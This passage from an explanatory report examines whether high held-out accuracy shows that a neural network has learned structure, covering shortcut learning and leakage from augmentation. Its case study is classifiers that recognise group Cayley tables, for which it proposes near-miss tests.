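# Does high held-out accuracy show that a neural network has learned structure? Shortcuts, data augmentation and the tests that tell them apart

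## What a held-out score measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy", or a square table of numbers "multiplication table of a group" or "something else". Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic with numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples with known labels. A network with enough weights can do this by memorising the examples, so researchers keep some labelled examples out of training and test the finished network on them. The held-out accuracy is the share of these examples that the network classifies correctly.

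People often take high held-out accuracy to mean that the network has learned the structure of the problem, which is the rule or property that makes the labels true. Mathematics is a convenient place to check this interpretation because the rule can be written down in full, which nobody can do for X-rays. A group, for example, is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The operation must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc), and have an identity element and inverses. The group's Cayley table lists all the products. Each element appears exactly once in every row and column, which makes the table a Latin square. From size five upwards, most Latin squares are not the table of any group, because associativity fails. He and Kim (2019), in *Learning Algebraic Structures*, trained classifiers to distinguish Cayley tables from other Latin squares.

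### The random split

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as relying on one simple trick, splitting data into a training set and a test set. A random split assigns each example to one of the two sets by chance. The training fraction γ is the share of examples used for training, and a learning curve plots the held-out score against γ.

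What the test set estimates has an exact statement. Take a classifier f, a test set of N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a loss ℓ that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and held-out accuracy is 1 − R̂(f). The quantity of interest is the expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over new pairs (X, Y) from the distribution that produced the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which R̂ is a sound estimate of R: the test examples are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Size is the easy one. With 10,000 independent test examples and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. Independence fails more quietly. Researchers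 who pick the best of many models by test score have made their model depend on the test set. And a dataset that holds several versions of one item does not consist of independent draws, which opens the way to leakage, where information about test examples reaches the model through the training data.

If the conditions hold, held-out accuracy estimates the success rate on new draws from the same source. He and Kim go further, arguing that because the classifier has never seen the validation data, its performance there measures how far it has learned underlying patterns rather than over-fitted. They are right about over-fitting, since a network that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the "underlying patterns" could be any regularities from the source that appear in both the training and validation data.

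### Unequal classes

Accuracy also has a simpler defect, and a better score can repair it. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 Latin squares, of which 50 are Cayley tables, and a classifier answers like this:

| | Cayley table | Other Latin square |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "Cayley" | 1 (TP) | 10 (FP) |
| Classifier answers "other" | 49 (FN) | 940 (TN) |

The letters stand for true and false positives and negatives. The accuracy is 94.1%, yet the classifier found one Cayley table out of fifty, and a program that always answers "other" would reach 95%. The Matthews coefficient φ corrects for this:

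φ = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

Here it comes to (940 − 490) / √(11 × 50 × 950 × 989), about 0.02. A perfect classifier has φ = 1, one that is always wrong has φ = −1, and one that merely exploits the class sizes stays near 0. (A constant answer makes the formula 0/0, and the usual convention sets that to 0.)

### Two rules with the same answers

The central difficulty, which no such correction removes, is that a test set cannot distinguish between rules that differ only on inputs its source cannot produce. Let S be the set of inputs that a source can produce, and let f and g be two rules with f(x) = g(x) for every x in S. Every training and test example comes from S, so f and g give the same answer on each of them. They therefore have the same four counts in the confusion matrix, the same accuracy and the same φ, whatever N is. A trained network that agrees with f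 on 99% of draws agrees with g on the same 99%, so no test set from that source, however large, gives any reason to say that the network approximates f rather than g.

Two rules f and g that agree on almost all inputs from the source distribution are also hard to tell apart by held-out accuracy. If they disagree on a random input with probability ε, a test set of N independent draws contains no input on which they disagree with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.001 and N = 1,000, that probability is 37%. If the test set contains one or two such inputs, the rules' scores differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

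*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The test pictures came from the same generator and followed the same pattern. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, the last because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on the test pictures but fell to random guessing on pictures where position no longer matched the class, so it had relied on position. This was partly due to its architecture, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have relied on position.

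Networks with the same design and training examples can learn different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to classify strings of parentheses. Every positive example was properly nested, and every negative one had unequal numbers of opening and closing marks, so counting the marks and checking the nesting would give the same answers. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The experimenters then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers but faulty nesting. Of the networks, 66 accepted every string, as a counting rule would, while 28 rejected at least 90%, close to what a nesting rule would do. Another 18 classified these new strings by the first symbol alone, a rule they did not use on the held-out strings, where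 it would have failed. Changing the random starting weights or the order of the training examples could shift the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points.

Simplicity is a common explanation for why training finds an unintended rule. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, idealise training as a search for the shortest rule that fits n examples. If that rule takes L bits to write down, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. The bound doesn't depend on whether the rule is the intended one, so a shorter unintended rule gets a better guarantee. For example, suppose a string of 0s and 1s is labelled positive if it consists of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among the 31 strings of length four or less, including the empty one, only 01 and 0011 are positive. A list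 of those two can be shorter than the general rule, and it classifies all 31 strings correctly but rejects every longer positive string.

Real training follows the shortest-rule ideal only loosely, but Yang and colleagues also found the effect in trained networks. They trained two networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions. One was given all the earlier working, and the other only the current subproblem. Both scored 99.6% on the longest computations within the training range. On computations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the network given only the subproblem still scored 99.6%, while the other scored 14.2%.

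### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut, roughly, as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on a random test set but fails on data that differ systematically from the training source (out-of-distribution data). A shortcut can rely on a single pixel. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using the same position and colour for every image in a class. A network trained on these images scored 15.56% on clean test images, while the same design trained on clean images scored 94.01%. If the test images had come from a random split of the altered set, they would have contained the pixel too, and the network would very probably have had excellent accuracy.

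A formal definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part, and call the label y. The spurious part earns its name if

- in training, z_spurious and y are dependent, given z_core;
- in deployment, z_spurious and y are independent, given z_core.

So during training the spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core feature provides, and afterwards it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. This definition works in its original setting, where a model uses rough measurements of a problem to predict how often one optimisation algorithm will beat another, because the measurements never fully determine the answer. It doesn't work when the core feature determines the label exactly. Once a star's shape is given, for example,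 its position adds no information about the label. Position and label are then independent given shape even in training, so position could never count as spurious. The same problem arises for Cayley tables when associativity is the core feature.

Two other definitions cover shortcuts that fit the training data perfectly. Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it agrees with the intended rule on every training input but has a shorter description. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious, even if it is perfect, when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A shortcut then occurs when a model relies on that correlation. Both definitions are compatible with a simpler one that fits all these cases, in which a shortcut is a feature or rule that predicts the label in the dataset at hand but not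 in data without that dataset's accidental correlations.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending time near water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one class. With mathematical objects, the second kind is the main worry, because one program may generate the positive examples and another the negative ones.

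### Permuted copies of a table

Cayley tables show how easily this happens. The identity element is listed first by convention, so the first row and the first column both read 1, 2, …, n. Suppose a dataset contrasts such tables with random Latin squares of size eight. The rule "the first row and column are in order" accepts every group table without checking associativity, and it wrongly accepts a random Latin square only once in 8! × 7! = 203,212,800 cases.

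Permutation augmentation removes that giveaway. It enlarges a dataset by reordering the rows, columns or parts of its objects while keeping their labels. He and Kim used it mainly to balance the classes, since there are only five groups of size eight. The left table below is the usual one for C₃, the group with three elements, and the right table is a copy with the first two rows exchanged.

```
1 2 3        2 3 1
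2 3 1        1 2 3
3 1 2        3 1 2
```

If the headings 1, 2, 3 stay in place, the copy is not associative, because (1·1)·1 = 2·1 = 1 but 1·(1·1) = 1·2 = 3. Moving the row headings along with the rows restores the group. The label "Cayley table" therefore means that some choice of headings yields a group, and reordering cannot change that.

The orbit of an object is the set of all copies that the permutations can produce. For C₃, there are 3! × 3! = 36 ways to order the rows and columns, but they produce only 12 distinct tables. This is because, for any element a, replacing each row heading x with xa and each column heading y with a⁻¹y leaves every product unchanged, since (xa)(a⁻¹y) = xy. A group of n elements has n such reorderings, so its orbit contains (n!)²/n tables. For n = 3, the 12 tables are all the Latin squares of that size. He and Kim list only 6 valid tables of this size,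 which is too few. For n = 8, the orbit has 203,212,800 members.

A model h is invariant if h(p(x)) = h(x) for every input x and every permutation p in the set. The true label is invariant, but the rule about the ordered first row and column is not, since it accepts the table on the left and rejects the one on the right. Augmentation pushes a network towards invariance by training it on many permuted copies of a table with the same label, but doesn't guarantee it. An invariant rule can still be wrong. One example is "the table has an even number of rows", which gives the same answer for every permuted copy of a table.

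### Three meanings of "it learned the structure"

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers first state the inference they want to draw from the score, then list the assumptions it requires. "The network learned the structure" could express at least three different inferences, about correctness, transfer or mechanism.

A network is correct if it gives the right answer on every input. One wrong answer disproves this, but establishing it takes a proof or a complete check. Such a check is trivial for the 12 Latin squares of size three but much harder for the 61,479,419,904,000 of size seven. Symmetry tests can show that a network is incorrect. Reordering a table doesn't change its true label, so a network that changes its answer must be wrong on one of the two versions.

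Transfer is the more modest claim that a network's answers stay right on a named family of cases left out of training, such as other groups, larger tables or scans from another hospital. The natural test is to withhold that family from training and score the network on it. Success supports transfer to that family but does not rule out a shortcut. In the solvable model of *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026), a learner that has come to use a shortcut fails on a new family only if the shortcut's correlation with the label drops below a threshold there, and does worse than chance only if the correlation changes sign. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) compared real datasets used to test question-answering models and found that they differ vastly in their power to expose shortcuts. It also found that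 training and test datasets share many shortcuts, which a model can keep using on the new dataset without losing accuracy.

Mechanism means that some identifiable part of the network computes the rule, for instance by comparing (ab)c with a(bc). It is separate from correctness, because an enormous lookup table could be right everywhere without any such part. Evidence for mechanism has to come from inspecting the network and interfering with it, and these two methods can give conflicting results. Among their two- and three-layer networks, Li and colleagues found attention patterns that tracked nesting errors, and 96% of the networks with such a pattern went on to reject more than half of the badly nested strings. But when they flattened the attention, networks with the more common form of the pattern followed the nesting rule more closely than before.

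## A test case: recognising the multiplication tables of groups

An exact rule determines whether a Latin square is the Cayley table of a group. The rule uses only the entries of the square, so anyone can compare the outputs of He and Kim's classifiers with the correct answers.

### The quadrangle criterion

Two rows and two columns of a table cross in four cells, and these four cells form a quadrangle. The quadrangle criterion says that if two quadrangles agree in three corresponding corners, they agree in the fourth. With L(i,k) for the entry in row i and column k, this means that

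if L(i,k) = L(i′,k′), L(i,l) = L(i′,l′) and L(j,k) = L(j′,k′), then L(j,l) = L(j′,l′).

Vojtěchovský (2007), in *Reconstruction of Group Multiplication Tables by Quadrangle Criterion*, credits the criterion to M. Frolov and restates the standard theorem about it: a Latin square satisfies the criterion exactly when it is the table of some group with the headings removed. (He and Kim cite the theorem too, but their printed version lists four equalities and no conclusion.)

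Both directions of the theorem are short. Suppose the square is a group table, with heading gᵢ on row i and heading hₖ on column k. Then

L(j,l) = gⱼhₗ = (gⱼhₖ)(gᵢhₖ)⁻¹(gᵢhₗ) = L(j,k) L(i,k)⁻¹ L(i,l),

so three corners determine the fourth, wherever in the table they lie. For the converse, take any row as the column headings and any column as the row headings. The entry where they cross then acts as the identity e. Now compare two quadrangles:

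- rows e and x, columns y and yz, with corners y, yz, xy and x(yz);
- rows y and xy, columns e and z, with corners y, yz, xy and (xy)z.

The first three corners agree, so the criterion forces x(yz) = (xy)z, which is associativity.

ProofWiki's *Latin Square is not necessarily Cayley Table of Group* gives a five-by-five Latin square that is not the multiplication table of a group. Its symbols are renamed 1 to 5 here, and its first row and first column also serve as the headings.

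```
1 2 3 4 5
2 1 5 3 4
3 4 1 5 2
4 5 2 1 3
5 3 4 2 1
```

Rows 1 and 2 with columns 3 and 5 have the corners 3, 5, 5, 4. Rows 3 and 5 with columns 1 and 4 have the corners 3, 5, 5, 2. The first three corners match but the fourth doesn't, so associativity fails: (2·3)·4 = 5·4 = 2, while 2·(3·4) = 2·5 = 4.

The known check doesn't require many permutations, because any row and any column will serve as headings. For a square of size eight, a program picks one of each and tests 8³ = 512 triples. He and Kim call the check inefficient because they mistakenly say it requires many permutations.

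### The experiments

For size eight, He and Kim generated 15,000 random Latin squares with SageMath. For the positive class, they took the five groups of that size and applied 40 random row orders and 40 random column orders to each table, giving 5 × 40² = 8,000 tables. They trained on 5,000 of the 23,000 examples, chosen at random, and tested on the other 18,000. Over ten repetitions, the Matthews coefficient was φ = 0.914 ± 0.027. They describe this as about 90% confidence, but φ is not the percentage of correct answers. If the classifier had the same error rate on both classes, a φ of 0.914 would mean an accuracy of about 96% (own calculation).

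For size twelve, where there are again five groups, the reported accuracy is 94.98 ± 0.93%, with φ = 0.90 ± 0.02, after training on 5,000 examples. The dataset sizes given are inconsistent. With 20,000 random squares and 2,500 copies of each group's table, there should be 32,500 examples, leaving 27,500 for testing after training, but the paper gives only 15,000.

He and Kim tried a small neural network, support vector machines (which separate two classes with a boundary as far as possible from both), and a classifier that combined support vector machines with decision trees, random forests and nearest neighbours. They found the combined classifier slightly better than the network, but they call all of these methods "AI" and don't say which one produced which score. Some of the best-known scores may therefore not be evidence about neural networks in particular. The question of what a high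 score shows is the same for any of these methods.

A year later, *Lectures on the Calabi-Yau Landscape* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2020) called the size-eight result perfect once about a quarter of the data was used for training, but added no new control.

### Withholding whole groups

He and Kim did see a danger in the random split. All the positive examples of size eight are rearrangements of five tables, and the copies of one group share their row and column orders, so a classifier might do well by recognising rearrangements of tables from its training set. To guard against "just learning permutations", they trained on copies of some of the groups and tested on copies of the rest. These runs used 30 row orders and 30 column orders per group and 2,000 training examples.

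The five groups are C₈ (addition modulo 8), C₄ × C₂, C₂ × C₂ × C₂, the group D₄ of symmetries of a square, and the quaternion group Q₈.

| Groups in training | Groups withheld | Withheld tables accepted |
|---|---|---|
| C₈, C₄ × C₂, Q₈ | D₄, C₂ × C₂ × C₂ | 75.94 ± 11.65% |
| C₈, C₄ × C₂ | D₄, Q₈, C₂ × C₂ × C₂ | 49.35 ± 27.36% |
| D₄, Q₈, C₂ × C₂ × C₂ | C₈, C₄ × C₂ | 73.93 ± 13.58% |

Every table in this test was a true Cayley table, so a program that always answers "Cayley" would score 100%. One that tosses a coin would score 50%, about the same as the middle row. The percentages are hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, the share of non-group squares that the same classifier accepts, which He and Kim do not report for these runs. An acceptance rate of 76% would show that the classifier distinguishes Cayley tables from other squares well if the false-positive rate were 2%, but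 only slightly if it were 70%.

The classifier probably accepted few random squares in the runs with withheld groups, though. In the main experiment, with 8,000 group tables and 15,000 random squares, a φ of 0.914 is possible only if the classifier accepts at most about 7% of the random squares (own calculation). The runs with withheld groups had less training data, so that limit doesn't strictly apply to them. But group tables made up only 11% to 15% of the pool those runs drew on, so the classifier would tend to answer "other" in doubtful cases. Most likely, the withheld groups share something with the training groups that random Latin squares lack, and the classifier learned part of it.

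The classifier did not learn the quadrangle criterion. If it had, it would have accepted every withheld table, whichever groups it had seen. Instead, its acceptance rate fell from roughly three quarters to one half when it saw two groups instead of three. The averages also don't show how the failures were distributed among the withheld groups. With three groups withheld, 49% could mean that the classifier accepted about half the copies of each group, or nearly all the copies of one and a quarter of the copies of the others. A standard deviation of 27 points over ten runs suggests that the outcome depended heavily on which examples the classifier got.

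### A rule that falls short of associativity

He and Kim nevertheless conclude that the classifier is "doing more than merely recognizing permutations" and that it detects inherent patterns such as the quadrangle criterion. One of their reasons is that machine learning has no good technique for recognising random permutations. Even if that is right, it rules out only the explanation that the classifier recognises rearranged copies. Many other rules also fall short of checking associativity, and some of them would score better than the classifier did. *Learning to be Simple* (2023) later moved a related task, picking out the simple groups, to a different input, partly to rule out the possibility that the results were "just an artifact of Cayley tables".

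One such rule compares two rows of a Latin square by sending each symbol in the first row to the symbol below it in the second. Wanless (2004), in *Cycle Switches in Latin Squares*, describes how this permutation breaks up into cycles. In the square of size five above, going from the first row to the second sends 1 to 2 and 2 back to 1, while 3 goes to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 back to 3, so the cycles have lengths 2 and 3.

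In a group table, all the cycles between two given rows have the same length. If the rows have headings g and g′, the permutation sends gh to g′h for every h, so it multiplies each symbol on the left by the fixed element t = g′g⁻¹. Starting from any symbol x, the cycle runs x, tx, t²x and so on, and it closes after k steps, where k is the smallest positive number with tᵏ = e. That number doesn't depend on x or on the order of the columns, and reordering the rows only changes the positions of the pairs. The square of size five therefore cannot be a group table, because its two cycles have different lengths.

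How much would this rule achieve on He and Kim's data? The figures on it from here on are original calculations, not published results, except where a source is named. Two rows of a Latin square never have the same symbol in the same column, so the permutation between them leaves no symbol in place. There are 14,833 such permutations of eight symbols. Those with equal cycles are

- 5,040 with one cycle of length eight,
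- 1,260 with two cycles of length four,
- 105 with four cycles of length two.

That makes 6,405, or 43.2%. This assumes that every such permutation is equally likely to occur between two rows of a random square, which is almost true. *Extensions of 2-rowed Latin rectangles* (Cameron, 2006) lists how many ways two rows can be completed to a full square, and for size eight the numbers differ by less than 3% between cycle types. Weighting the permutations by these numbers gives 43.1%.

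A stricter version of the rule compares the first row with each of the other seven. If the seven comparisons were independent, a random square would pass all of them with probability 0.431⁷, or about 0.3%. On a dataset of 8,000 group tables and 15,000 random squares, the rule would then make around 42 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.8% and a φ of about 0.996, above the 0.914 that He and Kim obtained. Because it accepts every group table, including every copy of a withheld group, it would also get 100% in all three rows of the table of withheld groups.

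The independence of the rows is an assumption. Kopfová, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotic probabilities in random Latin squares*, proved that, as n grows, the first two rows of a random Latin square become statistically indistinguishable from a random permutation that leaves no symbol in place. Their theorem doesn't cover three or more rows together, although in a note added after submission they mention AI-generated proofs of this and other open problems, which they have yet to verify. Kwan, Petrova and Sawhney (2025), in *Parities in random Latin squares*, offer partial support for independence. Each row is an even or odd permutation, and they showed that for large n these parities behave like independent coin tosses. Neither result applies directly to size eight. Kopfová and colleagues also point out that nobody has rigorously justified an efficient method of drawing Latin squares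 uniformly at random, so squares from a software package may not be quite uniformly distributed. But even if dependence between rows made passing ten times as common, the rule would still reject 97% of random squares.

This rule is partly structure and partly a shortcut. The equal cycles in group tables follow from a theorem about all finite groups, not from how the dataset was built, so a classifier that used them would have learned something true about groups and would be doing more than recognising permutations. But the converse is false. Wanless reports a class of squares of size seven in which every pair of rows gives a single cycle of length seven, although none of them is a group table. The rule succeeds in rejecting non-groups because the negative examples are random squares, which almost never have equal cycles, so a classifier that relies on it to reject them is using a shortcut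 created by the choice of dataset.

Nothing suggests that He and Kim's classifier followed cycles. Its scores were lower than the rule's, and following a cycle means using one entry to decide where to look for the next, which would be awkward for a decision tree or support vector machine working on raw entries. But the rule shows that a program can score nearly perfectly on both of their tests, the random split and the withheld groups, without checking associativity.

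### Near-miss tables

Better negative examples could separate these rules. A 2 by 2 subsquare is a set of four cells at the crossings of two rows and two columns, containing only two symbols arranged as a, b over b, a. Swapping the two symbols leaves every row and column with the same contents, so the result is still a Latin square. Deriyenko (2019), in *Rectangles in latin squares*, notes that the smallest possible difference between two Latin squares is four entries, and that two different group tables of the same size n differ in at least 2n entries unless n is 4 or 6. At size eight, one swap in a group table changes only 4 of the 64 entries, fewer than the 16 needed to reach another group table. The result is therefore never a group table, and the experimenter knows its label without checking.

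Here is the table of C₈, with symbols 0 to 7, after one exchange. The symbols 1 and 5 have traded places in the four cells where the second and sixth rows meet the first and fifth columns.

```
0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
5 2 3 4 1 6 7 0
2 3 4 5 6 7 0 1
3 4 5 6 7 0 1 2
4 5 6 7 0 1 2 3
1 6 7 0 5 2 3 4
6 7 0 1 2 3 4 5
7 0 1 2 3 4 5 6
```

The changed table fails the quadrangle criterion because two of its quadrangles agree in three corners but differ in the fourth. The first two rows, with the second and first columns in that order, have the corners 1, 0, 2, 5. The third and fourth rows, with the eighth and seventh columns in that order, have the corners 1, 0, 2, 1.

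Comparing the first row with the others does not detect the exchange. Before the exchange, the first and second rows gave one cycle of length eight. As Kopfová and colleagues describe, exchanging two symbols in the same cycle cuts the cycle in two, at a place that depends on how far apart the symbols are. The symbols 1 and 5 are four steps apart, so the result is two cycles of length four, 0→5→6→7→0 and 1→2→3→4→1. The same happens with the first and sixth rows. The cycles that each other row forms with the first are therefore still equal in length, and the rule wrongly accepts the square.

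A stricter version of the rule would compare all 28 pairs of rows. It rejects this square because the second and fourth rows now give one cycle of length four and two of length two. It also rejects every other near-miss of this kind at size eight. The tables of the five groups contain 272 subsquares to exchange: 16 for C₈, 48 for C₄ × C₂, 80 for D₄, 16 for Q₈ and 112 for C₂ × C₂ × C₂.

| Rule | Tables of withheld groups accepted | Random squares accepted | Near-misses accepted |
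|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cycles, first row against the other seven | all | about 0.3% | 24 of 272 |
| Equal cycles, all 28 pairs of rows | all | fewer still | 0 of 272 |
| Quadrangle criterion | all | almost none | 0 of 272 |

Of the 24, 8 come from C₈, which has 16 in total, and 16 come from C₄ × C₂, which has 48. An overall false-acceptance rate could easily hide such a pattern, so a near-miss test should report results for each group separately.

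Cruder rules would do much worse. A classifier might respond to the number of 2 by 2 subsquares. Kopfová and colleagues cite a proof that a large random Latin square has about n²/4 of them, which would be 16 at size eight. The table of C₂ × C₂ × C₂ has 112, and at least 88 remain after one exchange, so a rule that accepts any square with a high count would accept all the near-misses from that group. A classifier that judges a table by its resemblance to training copies should fail in the same way, because a near-miss shares 60 of its 64 entries with a true table in the same row and column order.

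An experiment could pair each Cayley table in the test set with a near-miss made from that table, and report how often the classifier accepts each. If it accepts 95% of the tables and 90% of their near-misses, its success against random squares has little to do with associativity. If it accepts 95% of the tables but only 2% of the near-misses, it is not relying on the crude rules or on any rule that depends on the general look of a permuted table. The near-misses should at first appear only in the test set. A later experiment could include them in training to test whether the classifier can learn the distinction when the data require it.

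This method doesn't work for every group. Deriyenko proves that a group table contains a 2 by 2 subsquare only if some element other than the identity squares to the identity, and groups of odd size have no such element. For cyclic groups of prime size, the more general exchange of a whole cycle between two rows doesn't help either, because it only swaps the two rows, as Kopfová and colleagues note. Near-misses for those groups need larger and less regular changes.

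A network could reject all 272 near-misses by using the stricter cycle rule. Distinguishing that rule from associativity requires squares that are not group tables but in which every pair of rows gives cycles of equal length. Wanless's squares of size seven meet this condition, and for size nine he counts 37 classes of squares in which every pair of rows gives a single cycle of length nine. None of those is a group table either, because both groups of size nine contain elements that produce cycles of length three.

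## How copies of one object leak across the split

In He and Kim's size-eight test, about 6,300 of the 18,000 held-out tables were group tables, and the training set contained rearranged copies of each of these, labelled "Cayley". *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) uses the term synthesis leakage when a procedure generates training and test examples from the same originals.

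### Augmenting before or after the split

Synthesis leakage can come from three ordinary steps in the wrong order:

1. Make m copies of each object and give every copy the object's label.
2. Shuffle all the copies together.
3. Put a share γ of them into the training set and the rest into the test set, by chance.

Step 3 splits the copies without regard to which object they came from, so most objects have copies in both the training and test sets. For each test copy, the training set contains on average γ(m − 1) other copies of the same object, and the probability that it contains none is roughly (1 − γ)^(m−1). With ten copies per object and γ = 0.8, the average is 7.2 and the probability of none is about one in two million. If copying preserves the label, all of these training copies have the same label as the test copy. A model can then score well by matching each test example to the training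 object it resembles and repeating that object's label.

Splitting first and augmenting only the training objects prevents this, because no test object then has a copy in training. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, recommends this order and also leaving the test examples unaugmented because a model may fit peculiarities of the augmented examples, and an augmented test set would hide this.

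Sometimes the data already contains copies when the experimenter gets it, because someone else augmented it or because a hospital scanned each patient several times. The experimenter can then prevent the leak by splitting the data by object, so that all copies of an object fall on the same side. Leaks can raise test scores substantially even when none of the copies are artificial. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of retinal scans in which splitting by image rather than by scan volume or person raised test accuracy by 5 to 30% and the Matthews coefficient by 0.07 to 0.43.

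Repeating a leaky split doesn't remove the leak. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repetition only reduces the chance variation in a score that still measures the wrong thing. He and Kim's φ of 0.914 ± 0.027 comes from ten random splits, all of which put copies of the same five groups in both the training and test sets. The small spread shows that the score is stable under that kind of split, but it is no evidence that the score would hold up under another kind.

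### What a lookup could do with the group tables

The calculations below are this report's own. They assume that He and Kim combined each of the 40 row orders with each of the 40 column orders, which is the natural reading of their description.

Two copies of a group with the same row order contain the same columns in different places. Here are two such copies of C₃:

```
2 3 1        1 2 3
1 2 3        3 1 2
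3 1 2        2 3 1
```

The columns on the left, read from top to bottom, are 2-1-3, 3-2-1 and 1-3-2. The table on the right has the same three columns, starting with 1-3-2.

A held-out group table of size eight has 39 siblings with the same group and the same row order. He and Kim trained on 5,000 of the 23,000 tables, so on average about 39 × 5,000/23,000 = 8.5 of those siblings are in the training set. The chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.783³⁹, or 7 in 100,000. Among some 6,300 held-out group tables, the expected number with no sibling in the training set is therefore less than one.

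A program could use this by storing every column that occurs in a group table during training. When it gets a test table, it answers "Cayley" if all eight columns are in the store, and "other" if any column is missing. The group tables contain at most 5 × 40 × 8 = 1,600 distinct columns, out of 8! = 40,320 possible orders of eight symbols. One training table supplies all eight columns for its group and row order, and there are only 200 combinations of group and row order. In about 99 random splits out of 100, the training set would include at least one table for each combination, so the program would answer "Cayley" for every held-out group table.

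The program would accept almost no random squares. The probability that a given column of a random square is in the store is at most 1,600/40,320, or about 4%. If the columns were independent, all eight would be in the store at most about 6 times in a trillion. They are not quite independent, since no two columns of a Latin square can have the same symbol in the same row, but the acceptance rate still could not exceed the 4% for a single column. The program would therefore score close to φ = 1 without ever combining three elements to check associativity.

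The program can match columns position by position, without working out how one table was rearranged into another. On average, 5.3 of the eight columns in a held-out group table also occur in the same position in some training sibling with the same row order. For a random square, only about 0.2 of the eight columns match a column in the same position in a training group table.

The random split doesn't exclude the possibility that He and Kim's classifier recognised columns, but this doesn't show that it did, and its φ of 0.914 is lower than the program would get. The leak also depends on the grid of row and column orders. If He and Kim had drawn a new row order and a new column order for each of the 1,600 copies of a group, only about 7% of the held-out group tables would share their set of columns with a training table from the same group, and the program would reject most of the held-out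 group tables.

### Shared orders in the withheld-group test

He and Kim also withheld whole groups, which splits the positive class by object. This split can still leak if the copies of different groups share something besides being group tables. He and Kim don't say whether each group got its own random orders or all five shared one set.

If all five groups shared one set of row orders, the usual first column, 1, 2, …, 8, would link them, because a given row order rearranges that column in the same way in every group. The runs with withheld groups used 30 row orders, so the column would have 30 rearranged versions, and every copy of every group would contain one of them. A rule that accepts any table containing one of these 30 columns would accept all the withheld tables and at most 8 × 30/40,320, or 0.6%, of the random squares.

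The classifier evidently didn't apply such a rule consistently, since it accepted only about half to three quarters of the withheld tables. But some of those acceptances could have come from shared columns. Drawing separate orders for each group would rule this out with almost no extra work.

### Eight thousand tables, five objects

Copies also make a test set look larger than it is. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the segments count as only 30 independent units. By the same reasoning, He and Kim's 8,000 positive tables count as five objects.

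A canonical form makes the count explicit. It is one fixed representative for each orbit, and for Latin squares it is easy to compute:

- Choose a row, reorder the columns so that this row reads 1, 2, …, 8, and move the row to the top.
- Sort the other rows by their first entry.
- Do the same starting from each of the other rows, and keep whichever of the eight results comes first in dictionary order.

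Two squares are rearrangements of each other exactly when they have the same canonical form. The 8,000 group tables have only five distinct canonical forms, while the 15,000 random squares almost certainly have 15,000. An experimenter who doesn't know where the tables came from can use the canonical form to find copies of the same object and put them all on the same side of the split.

How much the copies are worth depends on how similarly the classifier treats them. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective sample size as

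N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of test examples, m is the number of copies per object, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on two copies of one object. He and Kim's test set has about 6,300 group tables, or 1,250 per group. If ρ were only 0.1, these would be worth about 50 independent tables, and if ρ were 1, they would be worth five. For a true acceptance rate of 95%, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points with 6,300 independent tables, 3 points with 50, and 10 points with five. (With five objects, even that last figure is only a rough guide.)

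What counts as an independent unit depends on the claim, though. Apicella and colleagues similarly say that leakage has to be judged against the task, since some tasks don't require predictions for anything new. There are only five groups of size eight, so someone who only wants a classifier for tables of that size needs it to recognise rearrangements of those five, and can fairly include all five in both the training and test sets. But the test copies would need row and column orders that didn't occur in training. The column-storing program would fail such a test, because less than 1% of new row orders produce a set of columns it has stored.

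Even a perfect result there would be little evidence that a network had learned about groups in general. A program that stores the five canonical forms and compares each test table with them is correct on every Latin square of size eight, but it has only memorised five objects and would be useless at size nine.

### Oversampling and preterm birth

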